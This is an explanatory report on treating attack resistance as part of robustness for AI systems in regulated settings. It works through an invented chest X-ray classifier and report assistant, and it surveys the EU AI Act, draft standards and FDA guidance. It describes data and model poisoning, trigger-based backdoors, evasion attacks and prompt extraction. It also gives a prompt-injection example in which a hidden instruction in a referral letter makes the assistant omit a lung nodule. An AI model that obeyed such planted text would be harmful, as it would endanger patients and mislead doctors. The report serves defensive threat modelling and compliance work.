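# Cybersecurity as part of robustness for AI systems in regulated settings

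## How AI systems in regulated settings can be attacked

Robustness is an AI system's ability to maintain its required performance when conditions differ from those its developers built it for. Conditions can change by accident, as when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different from those the model was trained on. Attack resistance is the part of robustness that concerns deliberate attempts to change the system's behaviour, although the EU's AI Act lists cybersecurity alongside robustness rather than as part of it.

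In a regulated setting, a system needs documented proof of fitness before anyone may use it and for as long as it stays in use. Medical devices are a clear example. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance for devices that contain AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Under the draft, manufacturers would document risk assessment, data management, model development, validation, performance monitoring and cybersecurity, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

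Drug manufacturing works in a similar way. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft on AI from an association of medicines inspectorates, covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Its headings include intended use, acceptance criteria, independent test data and operation. The draft would have excluded language models from critical manufacturing uses, but the European Medicines Agency is reconsidering that, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a notice of a workshop in mid-2026. Similarly, a lender that scores loan applicants with a model must be able to show a supervisor that the scores are sound.

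Evidence that an AI system meets regulatory requirements applies to a specific model trained on specific data. An attacker who changes either one invalidates that evidence, but the documentation will look the same as before.

### An invented example

This section illustrates the attacks with a fictitious product and invented figures. A company sells a classifier that flags urgent chest X-rays. The company trained it on 200,000 images from 12 hospitals. The classifier reads 10,000 scans a month, of which 500 are urgent. Flagged scans go to the top of the radiologists' queue, so an urgent scan that the classifier misses waits with the non-urgent ones. An assistant built on a language model runs alongside the classifier and drafts the written report from the patient file, which contains referral letters, earlier reports and laboratory results.

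### Collecting and labelling the data

The data pipeline is the series of steps that takes a raw record to the model, both for training and in daily use: collection, labelling, storage, processing and input. For the classifier, it begins in the 12 hospitals, where staff export images and remove names. Radiologists label each image urgent or not urgent. The company stores the images, converts them to one format and trains the classifier on them. Many people can handle the data during these steps.

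Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from, or retrieves in use, to change its behaviour. Someone with access to one hospital's export could relabel images of collapsed lungs as not urgent, and the classifier might then learn to label them the same way. If the hospitals contributed equally, that export holds nearly 16,700 images, about 8% of the training data.

An attacker can poison training data without controlling the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the images and honest labellers then label them. It also distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, which usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, from poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases, which is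 much harder to defend against.

In drug plants, the main concern is attacks that are hard to notice. Maruccia and Costa (2025), in *The AI Paradox*, describe a hypothetical scenario in which small, systematic errors in training or reference data corrupt a model that predicts product quality, or skew a tool that helps staff decide whether to release a batch. Medicine outside its specification could then leave the plant with no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

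The documented cases of poisoning come from outside regulated settings. In 2016 Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail spam filter to try to retrain it. Both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning is otherwise difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. A classifier that a company trains once, on a closed set of hospital images, is therefore fairly hard to poison, but it becomes easier to poison if the company later retrains it on images from the field.

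### Training, and the parts that others supply

Few developers train a model from scratch. The X-ray company might take an image model that another firm trained on millions of photographs and fine-tune it, or train it further, on the hospital images. The report assistant's language model would very likely come from a supplier too.

Model poisoning means tampering with a model or a pre-trained component rather than with its data. For example, someone who breaks into the supplier's download server could alter the component before the X-ray company receives it. Model poisoning can also occur in federated learning, where each hospital trains a shared model on its own images and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a central server. One compromised hospital can send changes that damage the model for everyone. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, warns that spreading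 training over many parties raises the risk of tampering.

Poisoned data and poisoned components can both leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. A backdoored classifier might read every scan correctly except those with a certain small mark in one corner, which it always labels as not urgent. Ordinary test images don't carry the mark, so the classifier could pass validation. The attacker has to act twice, first to plant the backdoor during training and later to put the mark on a scan when the classifier is in use. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model persisted after the next developer fine-tuned it.

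### Release

After validation, the company packages the model and installs it in hospitals. An attacker can then replace the model file or change a setting, such as the score above which a scan counts as urgent. Long-established protections against tampering, such as digital signatures on files, deal with these attacks reasonably well.

How a company releases a system also determines how much outsiders can learn about it. A "white-box" attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and the model's structure. A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, and many real attackers fall somewhere in between. Publishing the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) would give everyone close to white-box access. An interface that returns a score of 0.73 gives a black-box attacker more information than one that returns only "urgent". A company can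 hardly keep everything about a regulated product secret. The FDA draft, for example, includes a sample model card, which is a short description of a model for people outside the development team. It is therefore safer to assume that attackers know roughly what kind of system they are attacking.

### Use

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. An attacker could alter the pixels of an urgent scan so slightly that a radiologist still sees the collapsed lung but the classifier scores the scan as normal. The attacker does not change the training data or the model. Evasion may work because models rely on image features that do not match human perception, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

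Inside knowledge of the model helps an attacker but is not necessary. Recent black-box methods, which rely only on the model's outputs, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an adversarial example. The X-ray classifier processes that many scans in about three days.

Attacks outside the laboratory are often far cruder than those inside it. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to check claims for unemployment benefit, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. None of the real-world evasion and poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involves a medical device. Lending looks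 more exposed than medical devices, because the applicant supplies the input and profits from a wrong answer. An applicant who discovers that splitting one debt over two accounts raises their credit score has found something close to an adversarial example without writing any code.

Unlike the classifier, the report assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the text a language model reads to make it act against its intended use. This is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker enters the instructions into the system, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in a document that the system processes later.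 For example, a referral letter might contain an instruction in white type on a white page to leave a lung nodule out of the assistant's draft, making victims of both the patient and the doctor who unknowingly opens the file.

Indirect prompt injection can be hard to distinguish from data poisoning. If someone plants a false earlier diagnosis in a patient file and the assistant retrieves it, that is data poisoning under CEN and CENELEC's definition, whereas a planted command is indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues, however, discuss poisoned retrieval databases under indirect prompt injection. Anyone comparing two test reports therefore needs to know which convention each tester followed.

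Other attackers want to learn something and leave the system as it is. A confidentiality attack uses a model's outputs or interfaces to learn its training data, its parameters or its hidden instructions. It comes in several forms:

- In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, so an unusually good fit gives the person away. If the training images came from a study of a rare disease, that alone would disclose a diagnosis.
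- In model inversion, the attacker reasons back from the model's behaviour to what the training data look like.
- In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a working imitation. The imitation is worth something by itself. The attacker can also study it at leisure and prepare adversarial examples on it, which often work on the original too.
- In prompt extraction, the attacker gets a language model to reveal its developer's instructions. For some combinations of model and dataset, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts.

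The FDA's draft guidance covers some of the attacks on AI-enabled devices. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, a note by the law firm Hunton, lists data poisoning, model inversion and model theft among the threats.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort the harm from an attack by the property it damages. CEN and CENELEC take over the definitions of an international standard, ISO/IEC 27000. Confidentiality means that information does not reach people or processes without authorisation. Integrity is accuracy and completeness. Availability means that an authorised user can reach and use the system on demand. (Writers on machine learning often say "privacy" where IT security says "confidentiality".)

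| Attack | When the attacker acts | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Collection, labelling, retraining; retrieval in use | Integrity; availability if the damage is broad |
| Model poisoning | Training, supply of components, updates | Integrity; availability if the damage is broad |
| Evasion | Use | Integrity |
| Prompt injection | Use | Any of the three |
| Confidentiality attack | Use | Confidentiality |

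An attack can reduce an AI system's availability without taking its server down, by making its output too unreliable to use. Suppose poisoning led the classifier to flag 30% of the scans that are not urgent. Each month, 2,850 false alarms would join at most 500 correct ones, and the radiologists would soon go back to reading scans in order of arrival. Attackers can also slow a system down, with inputs that force a model to do as much computation as possible, or with an injected instruction that gives the assistant a long and pointless task before it answers.

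For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a further aim, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

### Why conventional IT security is necessary but not enough

Conventional IT security protects networks, accounts, servers and software, and a hospital would need it even if the system contained no AI. An AI system also depends heavily on it. Access controls prevent unauthorized access to the training images, and an attacker who steals the model file does not need to carry out an extraction attack. CEN and CENELEC leave such measures outside the scope of their draft but state that they still apply, and AESIA treats AI-specific threats as an addition to the general ones.

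A single upload can pass all of these conventional checks and still be an attack. Suppose a member of the hospital's staff logs in with the right password, over an encrypted connection, from an account with permission to submit scans. The file is a valid image and contains no malware. The model has no programming error to patch, because it carries out its arithmetic just as its developers intended. But the image is an adversarial example, so the classifier sends an urgent patient to the back of the queue. Maruccia and Costa similarly point out that prompt injection remains a concern in authenticated sessions when software copies a user's text into a prompt without cleaning it first.

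An AI system that is not connected to a network can still be attacked through its inputs, such as a scan loaded from a USB stick. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a sharp rise in the FDA's security questions about AI, including questions about products that never connect to the internet. This is the impression of one law firm that advises device makers, not a count, but it is consistent with the fact that attacks can arrive through input data.

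Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work. A company that has to document its system's fitness will therefore have to rely mostly on tests against particular attacks as evidence of resistance, and somebody may publish a better attack soon after approval.

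## Where security belongs in a definition of robustness

An attack that makes a classifier give wrong answers counts as a failure of robustness in some frameworks and as a failure of security in others. The choice tends to determine which team tests for the attack, which file holds the result and which part of a quality assessment the result influences.

### Machine-learning research and the EU's 2019 guidelines

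In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compare the law with the technical literature. They write that machine-learning researchers treat robustness as one property with two branches. Non-adversarial robustness concerns unintended changes, such as noise in the data or a new scanner. Adversarial robustness mainly concerns evasion, although some researchers also include attacks that copy the model or tamper with its training data.

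Researchers measure both branches in the same way, which is one reason to keep them together. They compare a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on altered test data, and a smaller drop means a more robust model. The calculation is the same whether the alteration came from a different scanner or an attacker.

The result depends on the choice of accuracy measure, as Nolte and colleagues warn. Suppose the X-ray classifier normally finds 450 of the month's 500 urgent scans but only 350 when the images are corrupted, while its answers on the other 9,500 scans stay the same. Overall accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, because 100 of the 10,000 answers have changed. The share of urgent scans found falls by 20 points, from 90% to 70%, and a company could truthfully publish either decrease.

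The shared method also makes it easy to miss that an attacker looks for the images on which a model is weakest, whereas random noise is applied without regard to the model's weaknesses. A model can therefore perform well under noise and still fail against changes of the same size chosen by an attacker. Adversarial robustness is also technically one aspect of cybersecurity, so even in this literature it belongs to two fields.

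The EU began with a similar arrangement. The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's 2020 White Paper still listed it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission did not move it from robustness to cybersecurity until its first draft of the AI Act in 2021.

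### The international quality model

ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard, lists the quality characteristics of AI systems so that companies can check their requirements for omissions. It extends ISO/IEC 25010, a general model for software. In this standard, robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability, alongside availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Security is a separate characteristic, with sub-characteristics such as confidentiality, integrity and authenticity.

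ISO/IEC (2023) used the 2011 version of the general model for the first edition, and that version had no sub-characteristic for withstanding an attack. When ISO/IEC (2023) revised the general model, it added one, called resistance, under security. arc42, a reference site for software architects, gives its definition as the capability to sustain operations while under attack from a malicious actor, for example during a denial-of-service or ransomware attack.

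The second edition of the AI quality model adds resistance. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version of the draft, lists it under security and leaves robustness under reliability. National standards bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026. ISO/IEC lists the vote as closed, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* already refers to a final draft, but the text can still change before publication.

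An attack on the model could therefore fall under either robustness or resistance in the draft. Robustness is the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances", which include attacks. Resistance also concerns attacks, but its definition refers to sustaining operations. A classifier given an adversarial example keeps answering at its normal speed but gets one scan wrong. On a strict reading, denial of service belongs under resistance, while evasion attacks such as this one belong under robustness. A reader could reasonably object that a classifier which sends urgent patients to the back of the queue is not sustaining its operations in any useful sense.

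The evaluation guidance for the first edition, a technical specification (ISO/IEC, 2024), favours the strict reading. Its clause on robustness covers attacks along with rare events, abnormal conditions and hardware failures. It recommends adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), detection of such examples and checks for unusual inputs and outputs. A separate clause on security covers confidentiality, integrity and related matters. But the guidance is based on a quality model that doesn't include resistance, so it can't settle where evasion belongs in the second edition.

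### A framework for drug manufacturing

Altrabsheh, Heitmann and Lochbronner (2022), in *AI Governance and QA Framework*, set out a process for AI in drug manufacturing, which ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, published. One team develops the system and a second, independent one checks its quality. The system may go into use only after both have assessed it. The framework has five quality dimensions:

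- Data quality management: whether live data meet expectations and training data represent actual use.
- Use test: whether people use the system for its intended purpose, and in the intended way.
- Predictive power: whether the system predicts the desired outcome from its input.
- Stability and robustness: whether outputs stay consistent as the input data and the model change over time.
- Calibration: whether the model shows bias, overall or for particular groups.

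Altrabsheh and colleagues do not include security in their notion of robustness, and mention IT security only as a technical subject for later articles. Their notion suits a model whose input drifts, for example because a plant changes its supplier of a raw material. It covers evasion poorly, since an attacker can alter a single input on the system's first day, before any drift has occurred.

The framework could still cover attacks through its risk assessment, because Altrabsheh and colleagues want companies to fit the quality dimensions to the risks they have identified. But a company that doesn't think of an attack could release a model that satisfies all five dimensions even though a small change to one input would fool it. The rule that a second team must check the work is also useful for attack tests, whichever heading they come under.

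### The AI Act's division by cause

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Article 15(5) requires resilience to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues therefore match non-adversarial robustness to the Act's "robustness" and adversarial robustness to its "cybersecurity". They offer this as a simple explanatory model and accept that both legal terms can cover other things.

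Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, still follows the older arrangement by including resilience against attempts to alter a system under "technical robustness". AESIA takes a middle position in its guide to robustness, treating cybersecurity as a related subject that contributes to robustness by protecting the system against adversarial attacks.

European standards bodies follow the Act's division. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN's *prEN 18282*, covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks. In December 2025 AESIA still expected a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, but CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* now has a separate part for each. The German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Companies therefore have a draft European standard on attacks,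 but work on the one for ordinary robustness has barely begun.

#### The conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 already defined cybersecurity more widely than the AI Act does. Its definition covers the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats. A cyber threat can be any event that could cause harm, whether or not anybody intended it. Nolte and colleagues therefore call the AI Act's split artificial. They add that the two laws are linked, because Article 42(2) of the AI Act lets a provider rely on a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act as proof of meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. This suggests that the wider definition applies to Article 15 too.

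The wording does conflict, but the practical effect is probably smaller than it looks. Nolte and colleagues note that a certificate counts only as far as it covers the requirements of Article 15. A certificate that covers accidents as well as attacks would do no harm. One that covers networks and accounts but leaves out adversarial examples would be a more serious problem, because a hospital that sees the word "cybersecurity" on it might assume that someone has tested the model. Standards work also varies in how broadly it uses the term. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, deals with cybersecurity in a narrow sense separately from trustworthiness.

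The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also does not quite match the distinction between accident and intention. A member of hospital staff who submits an adversarial example from a permitted account acts deliberately, but is an authorised user and perhaps not a third party. One could answer that nobody authorised them to alter the system's outputs, or that the case falls under Article 15(4), which mentions faults that arise from a system's interaction with people. Intention is the safer dividing line for planning tests because it includes insiders.

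#### "As resilient as possible" and "resilient"

Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty is stricter for robustness than for cybersecurity. They suggest that this is justified because a provider has more control over faults than over the actions of outsiders.

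This inference is weaker than their other arguments. "As resilient as possible" can also be read as an admission of limits, which would make plain "resilient" the stricter standard. The argument from control is also uncertain, because the X-ray company does not control when a hospital buys a new scanner but does decide whether its interface shows outsiders an exact score. The same general provisions also apply to both duties. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of each, Article 8 refers to the state of the art, and Article 9 allows some residual risk. Nolte and colleagues describe the standard for attacks as only slightly lower, and they acknowledge that the Act is too new for any data on how its requirements work in practice. A provider would be unwise to rely on this wording to set a lower target for attacks.

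They also point out that Article 15(4) mentions technical and organisational measures, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. On a literal reading, Article 15(5) would not require a provider to train its staff or assign responsibility for attacks. CEN's draft cybersecurity standard is more helpful than the Act here because it also covers organisational solutions.

### Assessing a model and assessing a system

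The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses apply to systems, while most machine-learning research on robustness concerns models. A system also includes sensors, databases, user interfaces, network components and the software that prepares inputs and processes outputs. For the X-ray product, a published test of the classifier does not cover the conversion of the hospital's image file, the threshold for "urgent" or the radiologists' queue, which are also parts of the system.

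Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring each component to be assessed and the results then combined. The text offers some support for this reading, since Article 15(5) lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model as separate targets for protection, and Article 15(4) allows for backup plans in case a part fails.

Results from separate component tests are hard to combine. Suppose an attacker alters 100 urgent scans, and the classifier, tested alone, labels 40 of them "not urgent". The company also has an image-quality check in front of the classifier. Tested separately, the check catches 30 of the same 100 scans and sends them straight to a radiologist. If the two results were independent, about 28 scans would get past both (70% of 40). But the check might catch only scans that the classifier would have read correctly anyway, leaving all 40 to get through, or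 it might catch 30 of those 40, leaving 10. The number of missed patients could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 40, and finding the actual number requires a test of the whole chain. Nolte and colleagues mention such interdependencies as a difficulty. They are reason enough to use component tests to find weak points and to base claims about the whole system on end-to-end tests.

The distinction also matters when a company buys a model. The Act requires cybersecurity protection for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the largest ones, but does not explicitly require them to be robust. If the report assistant runs on such a model, the supplier's compliance file may cover attack tests but not how the model handles unfamiliar abbreviations or badly scanned letters. The X-ray company would have to produce that evidence itself.

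### The same corruption from a scanner and from an attacker

Suppose a defect in one scanner leaves a faint dark band across every image. The band makes the classifier miss 1 in 20 of the urgent scans it would otherwise have flagged. If the scanner produces 40 such scans a month, the classifier misses about two of them because of the defect.

An attacker now copies the band, pixel for pixel, onto scans from a different machine. The attacker has tested it beforehand and uses it only on scans where it works, so the classifier misses all of them. The miss rate rises from 5% to 100%, although the corruption is identical.

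| Classification | Faulty scanner | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | Non-adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness |
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| ISO/IEC 25059, draft second edition | Robustness, under reliability | Robustness, under reliability; possibly also resistance, under security |
| ISPE framework | Stability and robustness, or data quality | No dimension of its own |
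| AI Act | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
| Cybersecurity Act | Cybersecurity, if it threatens the system or its users | Cybersecurity |

The person who discovers a problem will usually not know whether it falls under robustness or cybersecurity. For example, a radiologist might find an urgent scan in the wrong place in the queue and see a dark band on it. Under the AI Act, the right heading depends on the cause, which may take weeks to establish, although the effect on performance can be measured the same day.

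If the company records one attack test under both reliability and security, it distorts the evidence, because a single result looks like two independent strengths or weaknesses. If it records an incident under both, the engineers might replace the scanner's detector, close their case and delete the corrupted images while the security team still needs them.

An attack that nobody records is worse, and it can happen even when no one is careless. The model team leaves attacks to the security staff, whose conventional checks find nothing wrong. Both teams' records are correct, but neither team has tested what happens when someone adds the band on purpose.

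### The working rule

From here on, attack resistance is a separately reported criterion within robustness, and conventional IT security is its precondition.

Security belongs within robustness because the patient whose scan goes to the back of the queue suffers the same harm whatever caused the dark band, and because many of the same measurements apply. It needs a separate result because the 5% from the faulty scanner would be a badly misleading estimate of what an attacker can do. The company can also put a separate result straight into the file for Article 15(5). Each test or incident gets one entry. If the cause is still unknown, the entry records the loss of performance under robustness and marks the cause as open. The company moves the entry to attack resistance if the investigation finds intent.

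Confidentiality attacks are harder to fit into a definition of robustness, because a leak of patient data can leave every output unchanged. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act still lists them with poisoning and evasion. They fit the definition if a system's required performance includes keeping its training data and instructions secret. Resistance to them needs a separate test result, because a model that resists altered images may still leak data.

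IT security is a precondition because an intruder who replaces the model file also invalidates the attack tests, which were run on the original model. Good IT security therefore does not count towards attack resistance, but a good attack-resistance result is meaningless without it.

To decide whether a weakness is specific to AI or a matter for IT security, Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people, and asking whether the weakness would disappear. A stolen password would work just as well against the new program, so it is a matter for IT security. A backdoor in a pre-trained model would disappear with the model, so it is specific to AI. The test works less well for the loan applicant who splits one debt over two accounts, because that trick might also fool a scorecard that a bank employee wrote by hand. The working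 rule in such cases is to classify the weakness by what the attacker exploits. The applicant needs no stolen account or faulty software and exploits only the way the system turns inputs into scores, so the case counts under attack resistance.

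## Setting the security requirement from the rules and the threats

A security requirement specifies which attacks an AI system must withstand and how much performance it may lose under them. The rules for the product set the minimum requirement and determine which documents an assessor will ask for. The company has to work out the rest from the threats to its own system, because none of the rules below gives a figure for, say, how many urgent scans a classifier may miss under attack.

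### What Article 15(5) asks for

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires the technical solutions that protect a high-risk system to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Article 15(1) requires the system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, so a single test before launch is not enough.

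Article 15 sets no minimum level of cybersecurity. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity. Article 15(3) requires companies to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but not resistance to attack. The article does not name prompt injection either, although the Act's phrase about inputs designed to make a model err arguably covers it.

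In its non-binding guide to AI cybersecurity, AESIA counts people inside an organisation who act outside their role as "unauthorised third parties". It also warns that legitimate users can attack a system, for example by extracting earlier users' queries. On this reading, a hospital employee who submits an adversarial example falls under Article 15(5).

### When the duty starts

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

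- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The X-ray classifier therefore has to comply by August 2028, assuming device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. A lender's scoring model has to comply eight months earlier. Neither annex lists medicines law, so a model that helps staff release batches in a drug plant will usually not count as high-risk.

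The amended Article 6 excludes AI that serves solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience from the "safety components" that can make a system high-risk. The exclusion does not apply to a system whose failure would endanger health. If the X-ray company's report assistant omits a lung nodule from a draft report, it could delay a cancer diagnosis, so calling the assistant a convenience is a poor reason to leave it untested.

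If the company sells one unit before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. A company that launches in 2027 may still have reason to meet Article 15 early, because a classifier that never changes will probably lose accuracy as hospitals replace their scanners, and any major redesign would end the exemption.

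Part of Article 15 may also stop applying to device makers. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. It must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. EU device law requires IT security, including protection against unauthorised access, but does not mention poisoning or adversarial examples, so it does not seem equivalent to Article 15(5) for these attacks.

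The European Union also linked the cybersecurity part of Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so this does not help the X-ray company. It could help a firm that sells scoring software to lenders, although the main product requirements apply only from December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

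National law can go further. Mondaq notes that Italy has had criminal penalties since 30 September 2026 for failing to adopt required technical safeguards in high-risk systems.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5). The draft covers high-risk systems throughout their lifecycle, and companies can also use it for other systems, such as the batch-release model. It leaves conventional IT security to other standards.

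The draft takes a company through the system's circumstances and assets, its vulnerabilities, the threats and the resulting risks, and then turns to measures. It arranges most of these under the five verbs of Article 15(5). For a hospital export with falsified labels, the five might look like this:

- Prevent: the company restricts who can change a label.
- Detect: a second radiologist re-reads a sample of each hospital's labels.
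- Respond: the company stops using the suspect export and holds back any model trained on it.
- Resolve: the engineers remove the false labels, retrain the model and validate it again.
- Control: the company caps the share of training data that any one hospital supplies, so that the next corrupted export does less damage.

The draft is less detailed on language models. It has separate subclauses for the five verbs under each of the five problems listed in Article 15(5), but only one short clause on threats to generative models. The draft will probably help the X-ray company more with its classifier than with its assistant.

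CEN and CENELEC accept that some techniques are not mature enough for every type of system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the company can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This exception is sensible but is also the easiest way to avoid an expensive measure, so an assessor should read these justifications closely.

On 7 May 2026, the draft standard prEN 18282 went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The German enquiry closed on 15 July. CEN and CENELEC forecast publication for 12 January 2027. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and holds comments over for the next version. If they use it for prEN 18282, the first edition will closely resemble the May draft, and problems that reviewers found may remain.

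Once the standard is published, the Commission must still cite it in the EU's Official Journal before authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirement. The first AI Act standard to be cited was EN 18286, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's December bulletin. EN 18286 supports Article 17, so following it gives no presumption about protection against attacks.

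A company can't use prEN 18282 alone, because the draft has no risk management process of its own and its results feed into the general one. The draft standard for that general process, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went to enquiry in May.

### Devices, medicines and banks

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device secure, and list its software components. The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity, which is not binding, explains how to meet these duties and recommends threat modelling. Both the statute and the guidance apply to devices with or without AI.

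The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names AI-specific attacks. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the draft as a 67-page document that covers a device's whole lifecycle. The FDA put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority topics.

Annex 22 to the guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the relevant text for drug plants in the EU. Its public consultation ended on 7 October 2025, and European Pharmaceutical Review expected a final version in 2026. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, reported in August that the final version had not appeared. It also points out that EU legislation sets the binding duties, while the GMP guide explains how to meet them.

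ECA Academy's *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* reports that the draft annex covers intended use, test data, change control, monitoring and, where necessary, human review. None of these is specifically about attackers. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many commenters want a risk-based decision instead of the proposed ban on language models in critical uses. If regulators drop the ban, prompt injection would become a concern in critical manufacturing, and the annex might have no rule on it.

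The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks in the EU since January 2025. It covers IT risk management, incident reporting, resilience testing and outside suppliers, but does not name data poisoning or evasion. US guidance on model risk goes back to a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, in which the Federal Reserve and another bank supervisor asked for independent validation and critical review of models. The letter is not binding and does not discuss deliberate attacks on a model.

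| Rule | Binding? | Names AI-specific attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |
| US device law, section 524B | Yes | No |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | No | Yes |
| EU GMP Annex 22, draft | No | Not among its main themes |
| DORA | Yes | No |
| US model-risk letter, 2011 | No | No |

The binding rules that already apply do not mention AI-specific attacks, and the texts that do are either drafts or not yet applicable. A company would still be wrong to wait. A device maker has to show the FDA that its device is secure, and a bank has to manage all its IT risks under DORA, with no exception in either case for attacks on a model.

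### Building the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of what attackers want, know and can reach. AESIA recommends starting with an inventory of assets and the people who handle them. The company then looks for vulnerabilities in each asset, chooses controls and reviews them periodically.

#### Assets and entry points

The X-ray company's obvious assets include the training images, the labels and the model file. Others are easier to forget, such as the image conversion software, the order of the radiologists' queue, the assistant's hidden instructions and the threshold for "urgent". The threshold is only one number in a settings file, but an attacker who raises it can hide as many urgent cases as one who retrains the model.

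To find the entry points, the company can follow the data pipeline and mark each place where it receives something it does not control. These places are the 12 hospital exports, the labelling tool, the download of the pre-trained model, the update channel, the scan upload and the documents in the patient file. The list also includes the score on the radiologist's screen, because an attacker can learn from it.

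#### Attackers

| Attacker | Wants | Knows at the start | Can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgruntled hospital employee | To harm the hospital or a patient | How the system behaves every day | Scan upload, patient file |
| Extortion group | Money | Public documents | Hospital or company network, after a break-in |
| Competitor | A working copy of the classifier | The usual methods of the field | Scores, through a customer's account |
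| Sender of a referral letter | A finding added to or left out of a report, perhaps for an insurance claim | Very little | Documents that the assistant reads |

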